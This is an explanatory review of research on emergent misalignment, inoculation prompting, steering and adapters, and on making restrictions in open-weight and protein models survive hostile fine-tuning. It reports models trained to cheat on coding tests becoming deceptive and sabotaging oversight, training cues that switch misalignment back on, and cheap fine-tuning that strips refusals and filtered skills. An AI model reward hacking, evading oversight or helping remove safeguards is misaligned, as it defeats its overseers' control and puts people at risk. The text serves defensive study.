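The explanation has gaps. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it isn't obvious why a villain would have such tastes. The dramatic results also come mostly from data that other language models wrote. When the OpenAI team trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

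### The aim of selective generalization

Most of the restrictions described so far start from something the developer can identify, such as another hospital's scans or a dangerous subject. Emergent misalignment has no such domain, because any question can bring out a malicious answer, so the developer has to restrict a character trait instead. Controlling who can use the model doesn't help, because the bad answers go to ordinary customers.

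Developers can't just limit all generalization, because good traits should spread as widely as possible, and they do spread. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%, even though health has nothing to do with code.

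Selective generalization means getting a model to learn and spread a wanted trait from its training data without spreading an unwanted one from the same data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, measure the second half of this as

$$\text{suppression}=\frac{u_{\text{ordinary}}-u_{\text{method}}}{u_{\text{ordinary}}-u_{\text{before}}}$$

where $u$ is how often the model shows the unwanted trait after ordinary fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the method, and before any fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning raises the rate from 0 to 40% and the method keeps it to 10%, suppression is 75%.

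A developer could score 100% on preventing an unwanted trait by not training the model at all, so a fair test has to measure the wanted trait too. Riché and colleagues add that the wanted trait should also generalize beyond the training task. If researchers only check whether a model has learned one narrow task, a method that blocks all generalization will score very well. The KL penalty, which keeps an RLHF chatbot close to its starting model, can block wanted learning too. Kaczér and colleagues found that it prevented emergent misalignment, but models trained with it did badly on a harmless arithmetic task that required them to change a lot.

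The simplest approach is to stop training before the bad trait appears. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because coding skill and misalignment kept rising together in their runs. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code skill by the last safe checkpoint. That checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, however, so a developer would need a reliable test for misalignment and would have to run it every few steps.

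### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to show an unwanted trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

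The likely reason is that training changes a model most when the training data surprise it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers in Spanish, and $a$ the internal score that produces it. Then

$$\ell=-\log p,\qquad p=\sigma(a),\qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}=1-p$$

so the push towards Spanish is $1-p$. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises this to 95%, the push is only 0.05, about 20 times smaller. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes hard towards those. This is a simplification, because both habits share the same weights, and the Spanish instruction did in fact weaken the capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

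To reduce emergent misalignment, the researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating or unpopular tastes, and the models still learned each narrow habit. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method and looked more closely at the skills that developers want a model to learn. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model only on solutions that cheated by passing just the test case shown in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model still wrote correct programs more often than before training. It presumably learned how to format code and follow instructions from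 the cheating examples.

Prompts that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked, which could make them easier to misuse. The developer also has to know about the bad trait in advance to write a prompt that asks for it.

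Anthropic already uses inoculation to train Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) by 75–90% in a realistic training setup.

### Traits that return with the training prompt

Inoculation might prevent a model from learning the bad trait, or the model might learn the trait but tie it to the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that the second often happens. They tested inoculated models and models trained on both harmless and bad data, first with ordinary questions and then with a cue from training.

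| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users request for teaching | Question presented as teaching material | Near 0 | 7.1 |
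| GPT-4.1: answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt | The inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

Mixing in harmless data did more to hide the problem than to solve it, while training on harmless data afterwards nearly removed it. The third row also adds a caveat to the result of one of the original controls, because asking for the insecure code works like an inoculation prompt.

The Hitler experiment shows how unpredictable the cues can be. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that prompt, most of the models trained with it rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. When tested with the prompt, the inoculated models nearly always did so. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", or after a request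 to be funny. A differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer such cues, so these rates don't apply to inoculation in general.

An inoculation prompt works like the stamp that switches a model's behaviour in applicability authorization. In both cases the behaviour remains in the weights, and the effect spreads unintentionally, to similar images with the stamp and to similar sentences with the prompt.

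Anthropic's setup may suffer less from this because its models learn from their own answers and reason before answering, both of which seem to help. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, restoring the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training on its own answers also eliminated the effect of loosely similar prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning cut the rate under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. But these tests used supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic's 75–90% figure comes from tests without the training prompt, so how Claude would respond to a similar prompt remains uncertain.

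### Adding or removing a concept inside the network

Preventative steering has the same logic as inoculation prompting, but it changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Kaczér and colleagues describe the steps. The developer collects a model's answers to the same questions under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" one, and averages the internal activity $h$ at one layer for each set. The difference is a direction that stands for the trait, and the developer adds a multiple of it throughout fine-tuning:

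$$e=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{helpful}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha e$$

Because the added vector already makes the model malicious, training is less likely to build malice into the weights. The developer removes the vector before releasing the model.

In a comparison of several defences, preventative steering was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, and the answers stayed coherent. It also made the model worse at learning the narrow task when that task was harmful, which would be a problem for a company that wants a model to write insecure code for security exercises. In reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning at all. This is probably because the model has to produce good answers before training can reward them, and a model that the developer is steering towards malice may produce very few.

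Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing in ordinary instruction data. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and misaligned models assigned low probability, and they left out refusals because these had made answers less coherent. Before anyone relies on this result, someone should test the models with cues from training, given what Dubiński and colleagues found about mixed data.

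Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite of steering and removes the concept during training. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for the unwanted concept, the method replaces the activity $h$ with

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $h'=(0,4)$. With several directions, the method removes them all. It does this both when the model computes its answer and when training works out how to change the weights, so training can't lower the loss by making the model more malicious along those directions. It has to fit the data some other way.

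Betley and colleagues cite earlier results in which this substantially reduced misalignment. But Riché and colleagues found that it generally gave a worse balance between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes a softer version. It first trains a misaligned copy of the model and uses it to find the features that cause the misalignment, then repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty for strengthening those features.

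### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can only inoculate against a trait it can bring out. A chatbot that refuses to write hate speech will also refuse with an inoculation prompt, so it will still assign a low probability to the hate speech in the training data. In June 2026, Riché and colleagues proposed replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove.

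They first train one adapter on examples of only the bad trait. They then attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. If $W$ stands for the model's original weights, $U$ for the unwanted adapter and $T$ for the task adapter, then

$$\text{training: } W+U+T\ \ (\text{only } T \text{ changes}),\qquad \text{release: } W+T$$

(Masking gradients during pretraining also collects unwanted learning in removable weights, but at a much earlier stage.)

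In one of the nine setups, the training data contained reckless advice on extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The basic adapter suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and kept about as much of the French. The unwanted adapter was trained on unrelated chats, which worked about as well as closely matched data in further tests, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

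One test trained the model on French text written in a cipher that it couldn't write on request. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach it both French and the cipher. With the adapters, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it saw no plain French in training. Inoculation prompting failed in this test. The restricted behavior is closer to a capability than a character trait, which suggests the method could have uses beyond misalignment.

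On average across the nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants with gates, which learn when to weaken the adapter, kept more. The confidence intervals are wide, so it isn't clear how much better the adapters are than the best older methods.

The basic adapter also left no surprising cues in the three setups where the researchers looked for them, while inoculation prompting left many. An automated search for other harmful prompts found nothing new, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. One reason to expect no such cues is that the adapter is removed before anyone uses the model, so no prompt can switch it back on. The variant that best preserved the wanted traits left some clear cues, but they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

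### Inoculation midtraining

A prompt written in ordinary words resembles many other prompts, which may be why its effect spreads to them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to avoid this by inventing a token with no prior meaning for a "quarantine" mode. They taught the token's meaning to a 120-billion-parameter model during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using about 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in quarantine and normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt placing it in quarantine, and tested it without the new token.

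The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. By the formula above, suppression was around 60% on both measures. To check whether wanted traits still spread, the researchers had also rewritten the advice in German, in capitals, as poetry and in Shakespearean English. These styles still appeared in answers outside quarantine, though capitals and poetry spread less than they did with inoculation prompting.

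The new token didn't confine the risky advice to prompts that contained it. When the researchers told the model in ordinary English, without the token, that it was in "quarantine mode", it gave risky advice 51% of the time, about as often as the model without midtraining. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the rate, to 38% and 43%.

The method is also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of quarantine documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model learned more from the descriptions of bad behaviour than from the statements confining it to quarantine. The same training method didn't work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion.

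Midtraining did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. Midtraining on the broadest set of documents kept misalignment near zero outside quarantine in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, it learned to follow them under both methods, but inoculation prompting suppressed misalignment better. Inoculation prompting also takes far less work, since it only requires adding a sentence to the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend replacing it with midtraining.

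## Making a restriction survive further training

Inoculation prompts and adapters affect what a model learns while its developer trains it. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can train the model further, and some will want to restore the restricted ability.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty update. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, then went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back afterward. It adds that fine-tuning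 on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A restriction on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand ordinary customization as well as deliberate attempts to remove it.

### The cost of undoing a restriction

No restriction on published weights can be absolute, because someone with enough data and computing power can ignore the weights and train a new model. Deng and colleagues use this fact to define success. They call a model non-fine-tunable if fine-tuning it for the restricted task costs about as much as training a model from scratch, or more. If $C$ is the cost of reaching a given performance on the restricted task, the measure is

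$$\rho=\frac{C_{\text{undo}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}$$

and the defence succeeds fully when $\rho$ is about 1 or higher. An attacker then gains nothing from the published model. If fine-tuning the protected model works better than starting from scratch but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model, Deng and colleagues count it as a partial success for the attacker.

This standard is sensible for a small image classifier, which is cheap to train either way, but stricter than necessary for a large language model. If pretraining costs $50 million, a restriction with $\rho$ = 1% would cost $500,000 to undo, which would stop nearly everyone. If $\rho$ is 0.0001%, undoing it would cost only $50. Both $\rho$ and the dollar cost are worth reporting, but many studies give only a number of training steps, which is hard to convert into either.

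### SOPHON step by step

Non-transferable learning (NTL) makes a model bad at the restricted task on the day of release. SOPHON, the method of Deng and colleagues, tries to make the model a bad starting point for learning that task. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L_R(\phi(\theta))\big]+\mu\,L_S(\theta)$$

where $\phi$ is a way of fine-tuning, $\phi(\theta)$ stands for the weights it produces, $L_R$ and $L_S$ are the losses on restricted and source data, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. If $\phi$ leaves the weights as they are, this is the basic two-term objective for restricting a model.

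No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, so SOPHON carries it out. Starting from an ordinary pretrained model, it repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on restricted data for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. Some copies also get a new final layer.
2. After each of those steps, test the copy on other restricted examples, and add up the losses.
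3. Discard the copy and change the original model in the direction that makes this total worse for anyone who fine-tunes it.
4. Train the original on source data to repair the damage to its permitted task.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds of this. The total in the second step is

$$L_{\text{FTS}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\,L_R\big(\theta_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\theta_i^{(k)}$ are the weights of copy $i$ after $k$ steps and $\gamma_{i,k}$ says how much that step counts. The sum covers the whole path because an attacker can stop anywhere along it. A model that failed at step 50 but worked at step 10 would be no use as a defence.

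As a shortcut, the third step calculates which change would raise the loss at the copy's weights and applies that change to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affects all 50 later updates, which takes a great deal of computation. The shortcut comes from meta-learning, where researchers normally use it to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Deng and colleagues use it to find weights from which a model learns one task slowly.

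### Why the loss needs replacing

If step three simply increased the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, training would push harder as the classifier got worse at the restricted task. As with inoculation prompting, the push has size $1-p$, so it is only 0.1 when the classifier is still good at the task ($p=0.9$) but 0.99 when the defence has almost succeeded ($p=0.01$). Training would therefore keep changing weights that the source task also needs, even with little left to do. The cap in NTL deals with the same problem by switching the push off at a fixed point.

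SOPHON uses losses whose push fades out. One of them, inverse cross-entropy, is a loss to minimize:

$$L_{\text{ICE}}=-\log(1-p),\qquad \left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial a}\right|=p$$

where $a$ is the internal score for the right answer. Now the push is 0.9 at $p=0.9$ and 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so training can settle. The other loss moves the classifier towards giving all $C$ answers equal probability. Its push on each answer is the difference between that answer's probability and $1/C$, which is zero once the classifier is only guessing.

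The choice of loss also determines how much the restriction blocks. Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled examples and targets one task. Deng and colleagues give the example of blocking the classification of faces by race without blocking other uses of the same photographs. The equal-probability loss needs only the photographs, without labels, and would block every classification of faces.

Image generators need a different substitute. A diffusion model makes pictures by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it. SOPHON trains the model to predict no noise in restricted images, so it removes nothing. The training pressure also shrinks to zero as the predicted noise does.

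### How well SOPHON holds

Deng and colleagues pretrained a classifier on ten easy categories of photographs and tried to block its use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, an unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an NTL model reached 84.4%. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON model reached only 15.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Its accuracy on the original photographs was 96.2%, down from 99.6%. In this test $\rho$ is well above 1. Across the other networks they tried, the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy a SOPHON model reached after the same amount of fine-tuning was 18.0%.

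The generator results are good but less conclusive. Deng and colleagues tried to stop a model trained on small photographs from learning to produce faces. After 20 training passes, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. But the error had started at 0.990 and was still falling when the test ended.

They report that the protection held across five optimizers and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. But in NTLBench, an outside test, retraining restored most of the restricted ability. The two tests used different networks and data, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a simulation can cover only some of the ways people might retrain a model, and its designers are likely to test the cases they had in mind.

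### The same idea in language models

Several defences for language models fit SOPHON's scheme, including self-destructing models, proposed by Henderson and colleagues in 2023, and tamper-resistant training (TAR), from Tamirisa and colleagues. In both, an inner loop simulates attempts to modify the model, an outer loop changes the original model so that those attempts work poorly, and a further loss term preserves ordinary performance. TAR also disrupts the model's internal activity on restricted text.

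Other methods leave out the simulated attacker. They are forms of machine unlearning, though here the developer wants the model to lose a dangerous skill, not one person's data. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the internal activity $h$ at one layer:

$$L=\lVert h(x_R)-u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_S)-h_0(x_S)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_R$ is restricted text, $x_S$ is other text, $u$ is a random vector, and $h_0$ is the activity before unlearning. The first term makes the model's activity on restricted text meaningless, and the second keeps its activity on other text the same. Representation noising similarly pushes the activity on harmful text towards random noise. In SOPHON's terms, both methods damage the starting point for fine-tuning and repair the source task, but neither checks how fine-tuning would then change the model.

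These methods take little compute compared with pretraining, and a developer can apply them to a finished model. Their weakness is that the knowledge is already in the weights when they begin. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without changing them. If that is right, unlearning by fine-tuning mostly hides the skill, and further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper with less training than it would take to teach the skill from scratch.

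### How defences added after training perform

Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems*, independent testers have found that the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. The ones that last longer tend to leave the model with much less general knowledge and fluency.

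In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight language models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. For most of these tests, they searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, much as a serious attacker would. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the strongest attack on one model cut its general accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may comply with every harmful request but give little useful help.

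Every model failed, with the worst attack on each one raising its harmfulness above 0.74. TAR did best among the defended versions, and its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's. But its general knowledge score before any attack was about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to answer in the requested format.

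Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities but left most of the harmfulness. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that the defences work no better on larger models.

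The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps of training and only 2% harmful examples. With some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can limit the training and screen the data. It offers little protection to anyone who publishes weights, since the people who download them can train for as long as they like.

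All of these tests measured whether models refuse. They don't show how well a model that never learned the dangerous material would hold up.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering pretraining data keeps a model from learning a skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of how long this lasts, in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some.

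The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep those that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier during pretraining and removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text.

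They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did badly on these and as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences in the comparison. (TAR was not among them, because O'Brien and colleagues considered it too expensive and delicate to run.)

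This is strong evidence that filtering is more durable than unlearning, but the resistance is still modest. The attack used about 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training their unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the attacker only had to bring the filtered models up to a mediocre standard.

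*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested filtering on a wider range of weapons. Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. On a four-choice test, for example, a score of 55% would fall to about 45%, because the model's lead over guessing would shrink from 30 points to 20. The model kept its useful abilities, but it also kept most of the harmful knowledge that the test could detect.

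Whether a restriction lasts also depends on what developers filter from the training data. Simple skills such as writing offensive text are hard to filter out. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that narrow scientific topics are too, but that removing whole areas of science can produce a durable restriction. A model can probably work out some of a narrow topic from neighbouring ones. One test found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter removed too little text or the wrong text.

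### Collecting a skill in removable weights

Selective gradient masking keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls where its lessons go. The developer reserves a small part of the network, with weights $\theta_R$, for the restricted subject and uses the rest, $\theta_S$, for everything else. During pretraining, each update to the main weights is

$$\theta_S\leftarrow\theta_S-\eta\,m(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\ell(x),\qquad m(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is restricted text}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

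where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A document about pathogens can change only $\theta_R$. Before release, the developer deletes $\theta_R$, and ideally the skill goes with it.

Masking can produce two models from one pretraining run, whereas filtering produces only one. A developer could publish the reduced model and give the complete one to vaccine researchers whose identities it has checked. As with filtering, someone has to label the restricted text correctly, and an attacker can still try to teach the reduced model the restricted material.

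### Suppression during pretraining

A filter only withholds text, so the model can still learn some of the restricted subject from what remains, and nothing in training discourages this learning. *Open Technical Problems* suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried this with a very simple method.

They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained language models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and they removed the top fifth of the text. They then used the most medical quarter of what they had removed as a negative example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents:

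$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_R(\theta)$$

The number $c$ makes this step 3 times as large as an ordinary one in the largest model and 5 times as large in the others. To measure durability, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters (millions) | Filtering whole documents (million tokens) | Filtering single words and phrases (million tokens) | Document filtering, then RMU (million tokens) | Document filtering with suppression (million tokens) |
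|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the restriction about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone did. This advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. Suppression hardly changed general performance. It lowered performance in biology more, as expected for the field closest to medicine, but in the largest model the drop was smaller than with RMU.

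A model's performance on the restricted subject before an attack was a poor guide to how well the restriction would survive one. In the 521-million-parameter models, RMU damaged answers to medical questions slightly more than suppression did, yet fine-tuning undid RMU with a tenth of the tokens it needed to undo suppression. Glarou and Jaggi found something similar when they changed how the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, kept its running record of past steps. Sharing one record between ordinary training and suppression made a 224-million-parameter model perform far worse on medicine, but nearly all of the additional loss in performance disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model was also terrible at biology. With two separate records, the model seemed less restricted but the restriction lasted longer, so a developer who tests only before fine-tuning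 could easily choose the wrong version.

Plain loss maximization works here, which is surprising given the trouble it caused in SOPHON. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six alternatives in a small model, including some that stop pushing once the model is only guessing, and plain maximization gave the best balance. They suggest that ordinary pretraining makes up for its faults by continually supporting useful predictions elsewhere. The 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps serve the same purpose as the repair step in SOPHON, but happen far more often. If $c$ is too large, the old problem returns, and general performance gets much worse with little gain in durability.

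The protection is tiny in absolute terms. Training on 2.09 million tokens, 0.010% of the pretraining data, undid the best result. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, that would take one H100, a common AI chip, less than a minute. The models are also small, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each version only once. The 20-fold improvement over filtering is a good reason to try suppression in a larger model, but the evidence doesn't yet justify relying on it to protect one.

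### Filtering protein models

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. In the October 2026 protein study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested how well this filtering works, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Models of this kind learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as language models learn by predicting words.

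The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the data, and others on versions with different sets of viral proteins removed. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and each ranking was scored by its correlation with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.231 without filtering and 0.232 with it, so the filter did not reduce the improvement there.

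The damage varied widely between virus families, however. About three-quarters of the damage to the largest filtered model's predictions of hidden amino acids came from retroviruses, the family on which unfiltered models did best. In the mutation test, the researchers could be confident of damage only for retroviruses. A filter can't remove much ability where the unfiltered model had little, so the same filter might have a larger effect on a model that understands other viruses better.

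Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Fully restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids cost between $47 and $79 in computing time, and smaller models cost less. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but not enough to deter anyone.

Some of the lost ability came back even without viral data. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. A biologist could therefore weaken the restriction unintentionally by training the model for work on non-viral proteins.

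The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". In an earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. They also found that a model's internal representations may already contain useful signals about viruses, which a simple classifier can read without retraining the model.

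### Why language and protein results look different

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard, while the protein study concludes that it isn't durable. Their measurements differ much less than their conclusions. By the same estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 12 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations). The largest protein model took 14 to 24. The conclusions differ because *Deep Ignorance* compared its result with unlearning methods that fail within a few hundred steps, which filtering far outlasted, while the protein study compared a cost of $79, which is very little, with what an attacker could afford.

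| Restriction | Tokens needed to undo it | Share of pretraining tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, 1-billion-parameter language model (medicine) | 0.10 million | 0.0005 |
| Document filtering with suppression, same size (medicine) | 2.09 million | 0.010 |
| Document filtering, 6.9-billion-parameter language model (biothreats) | Up to about 300 million | 0.055 |
| Protein filtering, 3-billion-parameter protein model (viruses) | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4 |

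The results in the table depend heavily on the test. The shares for document filtering in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 100. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model can probably nearly reach that level by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers, but it needs the facts to answer questions about biological threats, as in *Deep Ignorance*. The models also differ in size and training, so the table is not a ranking of methods.

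Some differences between text and proteins are probably real. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove viral proteins almost completely. An attacker can use the same labels to find exactly what to download. Dangerous knowledge in text is scattered across papers, textbooks and forums, which makes it harder to filter out but also harder to collect and check. The $50 and $79 estimates leave out the cost of finding data, which is very small for proteins but could be most of the total for text.

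Knowledge may also spread differently in protein models and language models. In the protein study's medium-sized model, removing some virus families did little harm to predictions for the remaining families, which suggests that much of the models' ability to predict hidden amino acids comes from learning each family separately. A language model can infer more from related subjects, because ordinary biology texts explain the principles behind dangerous applications. The 63% recovery from non-viral data shows that protein models can also draw on related data to some extent, at least when predicting the effects of mutations.

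It is also unclear how the amount of training needed to recover a filtered capability changes with model size. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford did not find this in GPT-2-style language models. If the protein trend continued, filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. That would be welcome, but the trend is based on five model sizes with one training run each, which is too little to forecast from with confidence.

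### When the user supplies the missing text

Even if nobody could undo a filter by fine-tuning, users could still put the missing text in the prompt. In an experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, a model answered questions about biological threats from a textbook or paper it was given.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking makes harmful text harder for a model to use, even when the text is in the prompt. The method changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that it no longer resembles the original activity. Circuit breaking therefore complements filtering, since filtering helps against retraining and circuit breaking helps against supplied documents. But circuit breaking is a post-training defence, and fine-tuning can remove it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood someone who both retrained the model and gave it the documents.

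Protein models may have the same gap. Some look up related sequences while making a prediction, and the protein researchers warn that filtering may be less effective for these models, though they didn't test it.

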